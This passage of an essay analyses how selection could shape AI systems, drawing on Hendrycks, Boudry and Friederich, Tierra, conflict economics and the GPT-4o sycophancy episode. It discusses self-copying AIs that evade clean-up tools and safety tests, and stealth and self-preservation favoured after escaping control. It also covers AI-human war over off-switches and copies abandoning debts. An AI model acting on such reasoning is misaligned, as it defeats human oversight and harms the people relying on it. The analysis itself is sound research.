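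One way to judge how much a system's spread depends on people is to ask what would happen if they lost interest in it. A model that runs only on its developer's computers would stop spreading at once, while a self-copying program on stolen hardware would carry on. Most open-weight models would stop too, but only after many people had separately decided to stop copying them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that the distinction is hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds, and propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

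### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks thinks people could lose control of selection while still formally choosing which AIs are copied. He argues that rivalry between companies and between armed forces leads organisations to hand more and more tasks to AIs, which are cheaper and more efficient than human workers. At first someone checks the output, but after months or years without corrections, the organisation drops the checks to save time. It replaces precise instructions with open-ended goals, and gives its AIs access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire to pursue them. Companies and countries that hold back lose to competitors that don't.

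This rivalry then affects which AIs are copied. Organisations adopt the most effective agents, and firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones. This satisfies Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks says rivals could prevent this process by coordinating, but only on an unprecedented scale.

The last premise is that selection favours selfish traits, those that help an AI propagate at others' expense. Hendrycks compares an agent told not to break the law with one told only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when doing so would help it and nobody would notice. He expects agents like the second to do better in general. If so, a few careful developers can't prevent selfish traits from spreading, because their scrupulous agents will lose to other people's unscrupulous ones.

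He argues that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence describes how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect, and searched 200 million moves a second. In the 2010s developers moved to deep learning, where systems work out their own methods from examples or practice. AlphaZero, a deep-learning system that started with only the rules of chess, could beat typical human players after two hours of practice against itself. It could also learn other games, which Deep Blue could not. But nobody can inspect its reasoning as IBM's engineers could inspect Deep Blue's.

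This history supports the first two premises, since developers did give up transparency to get better performance, and others did copy the designs that performed best. It is poor evidence for the third, because AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue. In the comparison of the two agents, the one that breaks the law has an advantage if its owner looks only at the profits, but an owner who has to pay the fines might prefer the one that doesn't.

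### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that the traits selection produces also depend on who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They include lions that kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he sets aside the distinction between blind selection and selection by people because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but think the distinction is crucial for forecasting what AIs will be like.

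Domesticated AIs would not necessarily be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Those AIs would be dangerous because of what their breeders wanted.

A market is a harder case, because the combined effect of many purchases may be something no buyer wants. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of two risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, although critics predicted that competition would erode reactor safety. Regulation helped in both industries.

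Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its designers understand much less about how it works. But they note that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, although potato crops occasionally turned out poisonous.

Competition made planes safer because customers could see the relevant failures. Crashes are widely reported, and everyone agrees that they are failures. AI failures are often harder to notice. If an AI gives bad advice that its user likes, the user may never find out that it was bad and may even recommend the AI to friends. The aviation example therefore gives little reason to expect competition to reduce failures that customers can't see.

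Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that knows how people choose and hides its selfish motives to be selected. They object that this explanation is nearly circular, because the AI must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. This objection is fair for an AI that schemes, but a population can evolve to behave differently in tests without any motives, as some of the 32-byte programs did in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues.

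### How breeders could lose control

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. But developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and people have been able to control other species because of their superior cognitive ability.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings a desire to dominate, but it is less convincing against Müller and colleagues, because skill at chess is useless for evading control. Skill at writing code, planning and persuading people could help a great deal, and customers pay for those skills. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more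 useful AI and a more controllable one.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs one of the three, raises a second worry, that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape it unless the control is perfect. Antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria in this way.

For example, suppose there are a million ordinary copies of a self-copying program and ten copies of a variant that can often hide from a clean-up tool. Each week the tool removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the variant copies, and then the survivors triple. After three weeks there are 27 ordinary copies and about 34 variant copies. The variant is growing by 50% a week, but the tool seems to be working because the total has fallen by more than 99.99%. About six months later there are a million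 copies again, nearly all of them able to hide.

A milder version can happen while people still do all the copying. Suppose 2% of a developer's candidate models misbehave in a way that its safety test catches nine times out of ten, and another 1% misbehave in a way that the test catches only one time in ten. Among the models that pass, about 1.1% misbehave, down from 3% of the candidates. But the kind of misbehaviour that the test usually misses now accounts for about four fifths of the misbehaving models, up from a third. If the developer builds its next models from the ones that passed, the new models may inherit mostly that kind.

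Tests also miss rare failures. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, because they can't predict what a system will do by examining its internals. If a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. At ten million uses a day, the same model would fail about a hundred times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that judging AIs only by their behaviour is probably unavoidable and carries some risk. He adds that dog breeders were in the same position. But a rare flaw in a model can harm far more people than a rare flaw in one dog, because every copy of the model has it.

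Müller and colleagues also doubt that there is a single breeder. A company may select for docility, and then the platforms that distribute its models may select for whatever keeps people engaged or gets past content filters. If 10% of the versions in circulation are not docile, and each leaves 1.5 times as many copies per month as a docile one, they will be the majority within six months.

Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred crops with no central plan. Dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs, and he argues that similar variety among the people choosing AIs makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. He compares AIs that platforms select for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Both are harmful, but the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

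He is right about where responsibility lies, but whether a trait spreads blindly or because somebody profits from it makes little difference to a forecast of which traits will spread. A variety of selectors protects against a bad trait only if they disagree about it. Dog owners disagree about size and coat, but if nearly everyone enjoys hearing that they are right, thousands of independent selectors will favor AIs that tell them so.

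Despite the sharp exchange between the two camps, Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues, and Boudry and Friederich all think that AIs could become very dangerous if they reproduce without supervision and compete over many generations. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks it plausible that someone will release them anyway, by accident or on purpose. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction.

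Researchers disagree about how close dangerous selection among AIs is and how bad it would be. Hendrycks thinks market competition already amounts to it. Müller and colleagues think AI is approaching that point, and cite tests of self-copying such as Palisade's, in which the models were following instructions. Boudry thinks it is much further off. He expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This precedent is somewhat comforting, but people write most computer viruses, and Boudry and Friederich themselves class most of them as only marginally Darwinian because they don't mutate.

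### What an imperfect score selects

Even people who fully control which AIs are copied get only what their selection criterion rewards. Suppose a company has many model variants and users give each one a score. The score is the sum of two independent traits, usefulness and flattery, which follow bell curves of equal width. The company keeps the top 10% by score and copies them exactly.

In a bell curve, the average of the top 10% is 1.755 standard deviations above the overall average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread.) The gain in any one trait, measured in that trait's own standard deviations, is then

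gain = 1.755 × r

where r is the correlation between the trait and the score. Usefulness and flattery each make up half of the variation in the score, so for both of them r is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Each rises by about 1.24 standard deviations. If the company could measure usefulness directly, usefulness would rise by 1.755 and flattery wouldn't change.

The problem is easy to overlook because the company still gets more useful models. Random scoring errors as large as those caused by flattery would slow the rise in usefulness just as much. Unlike a lucky score, though, flattery passes to a variant's copies, and the next round of selection can add to it.

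The result depends on how much each trait varies. If variants differ twice as much in flattery as in usefulness, usefulness rises by only 0.78 standard deviations and flattery by 1.57. Traits that are easy to change will probably vary more, and making a model more agreeable may well be easier than making it more competent.

Selection can also lower a trait that the score leaves out. Suppose users can't check whether answers to hard questions are right, so accuracy on those questions doesn't affect the score directly. If this accuracy is uncorrelated with usefulness on everyday tasks but has a correlation of −0.5 with flattery, its correlation with the score is about −0.35, and it falls by 0.62 standard deviations. Stricter selection makes it fall further. If the company keeps only the top 1%, accuracy on hard questions falls by 0.94 standard deviations, while usefulness and flattery each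 rise by 1.88.

This is a direct problem for premise 4, because accuracy declines here even though people are in full control. Deception can spread for much the same reason in Harris's model of AIs that design their successors.

Which model users prefer depends heavily on how often they check answers. Suppose an honest model gives correct answers that users don't want to hear, and a flattering model gives wrong answers that please them. Suppose also that users approve of 50% of the honest model's answers and 80% of the flattering model's when they don't check, but 100% and 20% when they do. The honest model then gets more approval only if users check more than about 27% of answers. Programmers can easily check that often, because they can run the code. Someone who asks whether they were right in an argument with a friend has no comparable test.

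### When approval rewarded flattery

Users' approval can select for sycophancy, meaning that an AI flatters users or agrees with them to please them. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025. It trained its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

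OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A blog post published that week (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's admission that the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". They had been asked to judge tone and style, with no mention of sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. Users reacted positively, which persuaded OpenAI to release the update. The same account says that training on the ratings had weakened the influence of other reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training.

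An A/B test is a simple form of selection in which two variants compete and the one that users prefer replaces the other everywhere. Here it favoured a variant whose answers were less honest. OpenAI hadn't set out to make a model that flatters users, and the model didn't need to want to spread.

The episode counts against Boudry's later argument, in *What Does AI Want?*, that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He is probably right that GPT-4o had no interests of its own. But users' approval affected which version OpenAI copied, and pleasing answers won approval. That connection is enough for selection to favour misleading answers.

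It also supports his broader view that AI developers still have control. OpenAI hosted the model itself, so it could start replacing a bad version within three days. He argues that companies generally respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so such behaviour lowers a model's fitness. Both points apply best to conspicuous faults. This update flattered people so crudely that users complained and journalists took an interest. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have done as well in the A/B test and drawn no complaints. And if OpenAI had published the model's weights, it couldn't have recalled the copies.

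OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that a large company with its own testers can select for flattery by accident. One case can't show how often approval favours flattery over accuracy. Users also approve of correct answers, and OpenAI's ratings presumably rewarded those too.

### Personas that users pass on

A company can change the criterion it uses to choose which AIs to copy, but nobody can do that when users do the copying. In 2025, Adele Lopez described a possible case of this, in which people pass the text of chatbot personas to one another.

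Such a persona could spread without being accurate or useful. Its users have to want to share it, and the shared text has to produce something similar in the next person's chatbot. Suppose each user shares the persona with twenty people, one in ten of them tries it, and the text recreates the persona for 60% of those who do. Each user then brings in 1.2 new ones on average, and the persona spreads. If a model update cuts that 60% to 40%, the average falls to 0.8 and the persona dies out. Accuracy matters here only if it affects whether people share the persona or try it.

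This would be a mixture of the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. People make every copy, so it meets part of the definition of breeding. But each person decides only whether to pass on one piece of text, and nobody chooses which personas become common. Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction for human culture. They think it is useful to treat songs, rituals and superstitions as selfish replicators as long as people copy them without much reflection, but less useful once people start to direct a tradition deliberately.

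To show that selection is at work among personas, researchers would need to count how many new users each version gains and find evidence that later versions inherit the features that made earlier ones spread. Descriptions of cases can't establish this. Similar personas could also appear in many places without any copying, because people who have similar conversations with the same model are likely to get similar results. To test for copying, researchers could give the shared text to some new users and a comparison text to others, and see whether the persona appears more often in the first group. Even a positive result would show only that the text can transmit the persona. Public posts are a poor guide to whether the persona gains users faster than it loses them, since people who stop using a persona have little reason to announce it.

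## Competition with and without human rules

Even if every customer is a good judge, the AI that does the best work will get the most copies only if customers pay for that work and the AI or its owner can keep the money. Premise 4 therefore relies on human rules of competition as well as on people's judgement.

### What the rules have to do

Suppose AI system A does four times as much useful work per hour as its rival, B. A will earn four times as much only if customers pay what they agreed to and can tell how much work each system did. A must also keep control of its money and the computers it rents, and B must be unable to delete A's files or frighten off its customers. The claim that better performers get more therefore depends on contracts being kept, work being measured honestly, property being secure and the use of force being limited.

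Where someone enforces all four rules, B can catch up only by working better or charging less. But many rules are easy to evade. Suppose honest work earns an AI $10 a job, while faking the results earns $14 because it takes less computing. If checks catch one fake in ten and the fine is $30, faking still earns $11 on average. The fine would have to exceed $40 to make honest work pay better, and a copy with no assets can't pay any fine. Hendrycks's imagined agent, told only not to get caught, would do well here. Evasion depends on other people's compliance, however. A program that steals computing credits needs someone else to buy them, so cheats usually do best while they are rare.

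With no rules at all, resources go to whoever can take and hold them.

### Hirshleifer's model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer published a model of this situation in 1988. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a general version. Two rivals each divide their resources between production and fighting, which covers both seizing output and defending it. They pool what they produce, and each receives a fraction of the pool equal to its share of the total fighting effort.

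Suppose A and B each have 120 hours of computing. A produces 4 units of output an hour and B produces 1. If property is secure, neither has any reason to fight, so A makes 480 units, or 80% of the total, and B makes 120.

Without secure property, peace can't last, because if nobody else is fighting, a tiny effort captures nearly everything. Let a and b be the hours that A and B spend on fighting. The pool is

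P = 4(120 − a) + (120 − b)

and A receives P · a / (a + b). One more hour of fighting raises A's share by about b / (a + b)². It also removes 4 units from the pool, of which A would have received a / (a + b). At A's best choice, the gain equals the loss:

P · b / (a + b)² = 4 · a / (a + b)

An hour of fighting costs only 1 unit of output when B does it, so B's best choice satisfies

P · a / (a + b)² = 1 · b / (a + b)

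Dividing A's equation by B's gives b/a = 4a/b, so b² = 4a² and b = 2a. B fights twice as much as A and receives two thirds of the pool.

Substituting b = 2a into either equation gives 50 hours of fighting for A and 100 for B. The pool is 300 units, half of what they could have produced. A gets 100 and B gets 200, which is more than B could have made in peace. B gains because it loses little production by fighting.

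If A had been only as productive as B, each would have spent 60 hours fighting and received 60 units. Quadrupling A's productivity therefore raises A's income by 40 units and B's by 140. If both spend their income on copies at the same price, A's higher productivity reduces its lineage's share of the population, contrary to premise 3.

### What the result depends on

Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that the less productive side has the better chance of winning in a wide class of such models, but the two-thirds figure is specific to this one. If shares depend on the square root of fighting effort, B gets 61%, and the rivals waste a third of their potential output instead of half. A's share falls as A becomes more productive, but never below 29%, because B stops producing altogether once A is about 5.8 times as productive as B.

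In this model, having more resources than B doesn't get A a larger share. If the two are equally productive but A has 150 hours and B has 90, each spends 60 hours on fighting and gets half the pool. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It holds only if B has at least a third of A's resources, and it can fail if the rivals dislike risk or if production requires combining what each supplies.

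The model also assumes that A and B fight equally well. That is doubtful for AI, since a system that writes code quickly may also be good at breaking into computers. If an hour of A's fighting is as effective as four of B's, A is four times as good at everything but gets only about 55% of the pool, compared with the 80% it would have with secure property.

The most important assumption is probably that rivals can seize everything. The results below are for the case where rules protect part of each rival's output and only the rest goes into the pool.

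| Output safe from seizure | A's income | B's income | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 50% | 265 | 211 | 56% |
| 90% | 435 | 145 | 75% |
| All | 480 | 120 | 80% |

Even imperfect rules can make good work worthwhile, since protecting around 40% of output is enough for A to match B. But B earns more than 120 units in every row except the last, so it gains from any gap in the rules.

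"Fighting" need not involve force. Economists use the same type of equation for advertising and lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a larger share of something. Two AI systems competing for a company's budget could each divide their effort between doing the work and persuading managers that they did it. The system that is worse at the work gives up less by spending time on persuasion.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer doubted that a contest without rules could continue indefinitely. He considered it stable only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may collapse into formless disorder or give way to a hierarchy. In the example, A's lineage will shrink on an income of 100 units if it needs 110 to replace the copies it loses. B would eventually have nobody to take from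 and would have to live on the 120 units it can make itself.

A world without rules isn't necessarily at war. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* covers contests in which victory depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. The outcome is peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the conditions.

### Hawks and doves

In Hirshleifer's model, rivals adjust how much they fight. Biologists often use a simpler model, the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s to explain why animals so often avoid serious fights. Each individual follows a fixed strategy, and biologists use the model to work out how common the fighters become.

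Two individuals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove retreats if the other fights. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each gets V/2 on average.

If a share p of the population are hawks, the average results are

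hawk: p · (V − C)/2 + (1 − p) · V

dove: (1 − p) · V/2

Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks, p, equals V/C. Above that share, hawks meet each other so often that doves do better, and below it hawks do better. The share of hawks therefore settles at V/C, as long as the harm from an injury (C) is greater than the value of the resource (V).

Suppose two self-copying programs want the same idle computer, which is worth 10 units to either, and losing a fight means losing 40 units. The population settles at 25% hawks, which always fight, and 75% doves, which never do. Each program then averages 3.75 units per encounter. They would average 5 if all were doves, but hawks could easily spread in an all-dove population.

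Losing a fight might harm an AI much less than it harms an animal, because the AI's lineage can restore a deleted copy from a backup. If losing does 12 units of harm instead of 40, the share of hawks rises to 83%, and if it does less than 10, every program fights. But a fight that alerts the computer's owner could badly harm both sides.

Some respect for property can survive without police. Programs could follow a convention of fighting for a computer they already hold and retreating from one that another program holds. If every program does this and is the holder half the time, each averages 5 units per encounter. A hawk that joins this population gets 10 when it is the holder. When it is the intruder, it has to fight and gets −15 on average, so it loses an average of 2.5 units per encounter. The convention holds as long as the loser of a fight loses more than the computer is worth and both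 programs can tell which of them got there first.

### Tierra

The self-copying programs in Tierra were subject to one property rule and evolved ways to exploit what it did not cover. The biologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Random errors changed some of the copies, and whenever the memory was about 80% full, the simulator removed programs, mostly those that were old or had made many errors.

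A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run any other program's code. Ray added the restriction on writing because programs in some earlier simulations had destroyed one another on contact.

A single wrong bit could create a parasite. The original program measured its own length by searching for a marker at its end. One mutation made the marker in front of its copying code match the end marker, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring with no copying code. When one of these parasites tried to reproduce, the simulator searched nearby memory for the missing code and found it in a neighbour. The parasite used that code to copy itself. Because it had only about half as many instructions to copy as its host, it could reproduce faster.

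These parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them. When hosts became rare, most parasites were too far from any copying code to reproduce. They died off and the hosts recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite that could overcome this resistance evolved later. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and reset it to copy the hyper-parasite instead.

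The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The programs that remained were closely related, and some evolved to depend on their neighbours to pass control back to them. This cooperation let them shrink to 61 instructions. Then cheats of only 27 instructions got between the cooperating programs and took control as it passed from one to the next.

More variety survived when one program exploited others. Ray put 20 sizes of self-copying program together with mutation switched off, and only eight sizes were left after the computer had executed 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 15 of the original sizes were left after 35 million instructions.

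The parasites copied themselves quickly, so Tierra supports the claim that fast copying spreads. But they were fast because they relied on other programs for part of the copying, and none was better than its host at anything a customer would pay for. Ray's detailed study of hosts and parasites also used runs in which the simulator favoured small programs, which gave the parasites an extra advantage.

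### Which traits spread without rules

Appropriation, defence and concealment all become more valuable as enforcement weakens.

| Rules | How a variant gets resources | Traits that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | Sells work that customers can check | Speed, accuracy and low cost |
| Evaded | Sells real or faked work, and steals when nobody is likely to notice | Passing checks, concealment, skill at finding gaps |
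| Absent | Takes computers and money, and holds on to them | Appropriation, defence, concealment |

In the essay *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel predicts that selection among AIs that have escaped human control would favour traits including stealth, self-preservation, cooperation with similar models, self-modification and intelligence. A stealthy AI might use few resources and copy itself slowly to avoid an investigation.

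Stealth can conflict with copying speed. Suppose one program makes a copy every day but survives for an average of only 20 hours before someone finds it. It leaves fewer than one successor on average, so it dies out. A program that makes a copy once a week and survives for 30 days leaves about four. Stealth loses this advantage if defenders are slow. If the fast program survived for a week, it would leave seven successors, and much sooner.

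Greater intelligence can help a model find more ways to survive and avoid countermeasures. Predictive accuracy is also useful to a model that steals computing power, because it has to identify which computers are unsecured and which are monitored. Speed and accuracy might therefore still spread without human rules, but selection would favor them for their use in break-ins and evasion rather than in work for customers.

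### Whether ruthless rivalry is a projection

Much of this picture comes from economists' models of war and biologists' models of animal fights, so it may wrongly attribute the habits of people and animals to machines that have never had to fight for food, mates or territory. Ray's work gives grounds for this suspicion. He told the University of Delaware Messenger that exploitation among his programs was "just the way it works in the biological world". Nobody programmed them to be parasites, but he had designed their world by analogy with organic life, with scarce resources, mutation and death.

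The objection works well against anyone who assumes that AIs will want to dominate. It is weaker against an argument from selection, because Tierra's parasites spread without wanting anything. But it does point to the models' assumption that rivals can't do better than fight or back down. AIs might be able to inspect each other's code before making a deal, or merge into one system that pursues both sets of goals. Partnership was possible even in Tierra. Ray split his original program into two incomplete ones that could not copy themselves alone but formed a stable pair in which both reproduced. He didn't know whether such pairs would evolve unaided.

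A and B lose 300 of the 600 units they could have produced by fighting, so they have a strong reason to bargain. If they could bind themselves not to fight and split the saving equally, A would get 250 units and B would get 350. B, which produces a fifth of the output, would still receive 58% of it, because the bargain starts from what each could win by fighting. The ability to threaten may therefore still be an advantage among AIs that don't fight.

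Rivals who can't make binding agreements may settle each dispute peacefully but keep their weapons for the next negotiation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this can be almost as wasteful as fighting. If rivals divide their output in proportion to their fighting effort, they put as much effort into arming as they would for a war and avoid only the destruction.

Other ways of dividing output are less wasteful. Suppose two equally productive rivals have 120 hours each, a war would destroy half of their output, and they agree to split equally whatever they save by avoiding it. Each then spends 40 hours on arming instead of 60. Caring more about the future doesn't always make rivals more likely to avoid war, because a war can decide who is stronger for years, while a settlement has to be renegotiated.

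Merging would end the need to bargain, but each side would have to trust the merged system to pursue the agreed goals, and whichever side built it could cheat. Trust should be easier between identical copies.

### Bargaining between AIs and people

People could be AIs' rivals as well as their customers. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, plan strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He applies a standard model of war in which two sides either divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it, and fighting destroys part of the pot.

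If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect to get 40% from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. Wars still happen, and Goldstein thinks the usual explanations for this apply especially strongly to AIs and humans.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a settlement. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of what is at stake by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and AIs may interpret evidence differently from people. He also expects some people to be overconfident, since many doubt that AIs could ever be independent agents.

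Power shifts can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose there is a new pot every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would give the winner every pot, each reduced by 20%. Humanity has a 70% chance of winning this year, but its chance will fall to 20% next year and stay there. Fighting now gives it 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6 pots on average. If it keeps the peace, the AIs might offer it all of this year's pot. From next year, they could expect 64% of each pot by fighting, so they would have no reason to leave humanity more than 36%. Humanity's best peaceful total is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.36, or 4.24 pots, which is less than it expects from fighting now. The AIs could promise more, but humanity could not enforce the promise once they were stronger.

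Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, because gradual shifts leave more time to adjust the bargain. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, AIs that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

Goldstein's remaining concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both sides can recognise the boundary and have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Here, holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

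Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, slowing their growth and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that humans and AIs have a border to respect. His analysis depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. He excludes AIs far stronger than humans because, he argues, they would have no reason to bargain.

### Property and contract rights for AIs

Goldstein also recommends more trade between AIs and people, which would give both sides more to lose from a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling or destroying the other no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

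Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations and states already have such rights, as they point out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The purpose is to keep humans safe, and they think that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to achieve this. Contracts would allow a long series of small trades, and they argue that the gains from trade far exceed those from war. According to *Beyond Control*, a forum post about the proposal, a simple promise of peace isn't enough because it holds only under narrow conditions, and a slight change in the balance of power could end it.

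Suppose trade with people earns AIs 3 units a year, while a successful attack would bring them 20 units once and end the trade. Keeping the peace earns them more if they expect it to last at least seven years. Each side can also start with small deals and stop if the other cheats, so neither has to risk everything on one promise.

The same example shows how Goldstein's power shifts could undermine the proposal. If AIs become strong enough to gain 200 units from an attack, they would need to expect 67 years of trade for peace to be worth more. Peace lasts if the value of trade grows as fast as the AIs' power, which requires people to keep producing things that AIs can't make more cheaply. If AIs eventually do almost all work better and more cheaply, people may have little to offer apart from the land, chips and power stations they own, which AIs might find cheaper to take than to rent.

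Enforcement is another difficulty. A court can make a company pay damages because the company has assets and can't easily vanish, but an AI can copy itself to another country and delete the original. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a contract signed by one copy binds the others. If every new copy started free of debt, a lineage could borrow money, spend it on copies and abandon the borrower.

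Property rights would also affect selection. An AI that owns its earnings can pay for copies of itself without waiting for an owner to pay, and the lineages that spend the largest share of their income on copying would tend to spread. Secure property would reward useful work, as premise 4 requires, but it would also remove one way people control the number of AIs. A law could let AIs trade but forbid them to spend the proceeds on copies, though AIs that aim to multiply would then gain less from keeping the peace.

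## Cooperation among copies

If a lineage of AIs borrows money through one copy and then abandons that copy, the copy goes bankrupt but the lineage grows. The competitor in premise 3 may therefore be a group of copies, and a group can behave differently from its members. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can overturn the preferences of individual models, depending on how many interact.

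### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping others at one's own expense. Let c be the number of offspring the helper gives up, b the number the recipient gains, and r their relatedness. Helping spreads when

rb > c

Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helping trait. If a share p of the population carries the trait, and a share q of those whom its carriers help, then

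r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

When help goes to random members of the population, q equals p, so r is 0 and selection never favors helping. For full siblings in most animals, r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the helper's loss. For exact copies, r is 1, so the benefit only has to exceed the loss. A copy that would have left three successors could spread its traits by deleting itself if that let other copies leave four extra successors. But the benefit shrinks if those extra successors displace other members of the same lineage, as they might on hardware the lineage has already filled.

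An animal's cells are close genetic copies of one another, and they cooperate even though most of them leave no descendants outside the body. This cooperation fails in cancer, which begins when mutated cells multiply at the expense of the rest.

AI copies also diverge when people retrain them or when they edit their own notes. Suppose the helping trait is rare elsewhere, each new copy has a 2% chance of losing it, and no copy regains it. If a helper and another copy last shared an ancestor ten generations ago, the other copy has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of still having the trait. After fifty generations the chance is 36%, and the recipient must gain about 2.7 times what the helper loses for the trait to spread. Copies with identical weights can still lose the trait if it is in their instructions.

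Outsiders can also imitate the signs that copies use to recognise one another. A checksum can confirm that two files match, but a program on a distant machine could send a checksum copied from elsewhere. If the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, and the helping trait is rare, helping stops giving the copies a net benefit once outsiders receive more than two thirds of the help.

Some language-model agents may not need such proof to favour their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites reports that agents do so even when the group labels are arbitrary, though it also cites work that casts doubt on this interpretation. Its own experiments put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups. The agents did not leave on their own initiative to join a richer group, even when moving was free.

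### Shared code and different goals

Two copies of one model can have conflicting goals even though their weights are identical, for example when one works for a buyer and the other for a seller, each with instructions to get the better price.

Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee that models will help their copies. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a 20-round game. Each round, both models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the two split it equally. Each contributed point returned 0.8 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 and the partner gained 0.8. By Hamilton's rule, models should contribute whenever their relatedness, r, is above 0.25, so two exact copies should contribute everything.

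Long and Teplica told the models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves, though each actually played a different model. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less when told they were playing themselves, by an average of 0.4 to 2.8 points a round. In a second version, which reworded the instructions and didn't ask the models to explain their choices, the difference was under half a point, and one model contributed slightly more when told it was playing itself.

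Models don't reliably help a partner just because they believe it is the same model, which suggests that developers or selection would have to produce such help. This doesn't refute Hamilton's rule, which predicts what selection would favour, because nobody had selected these models for helping their copies.

### Selection between groups

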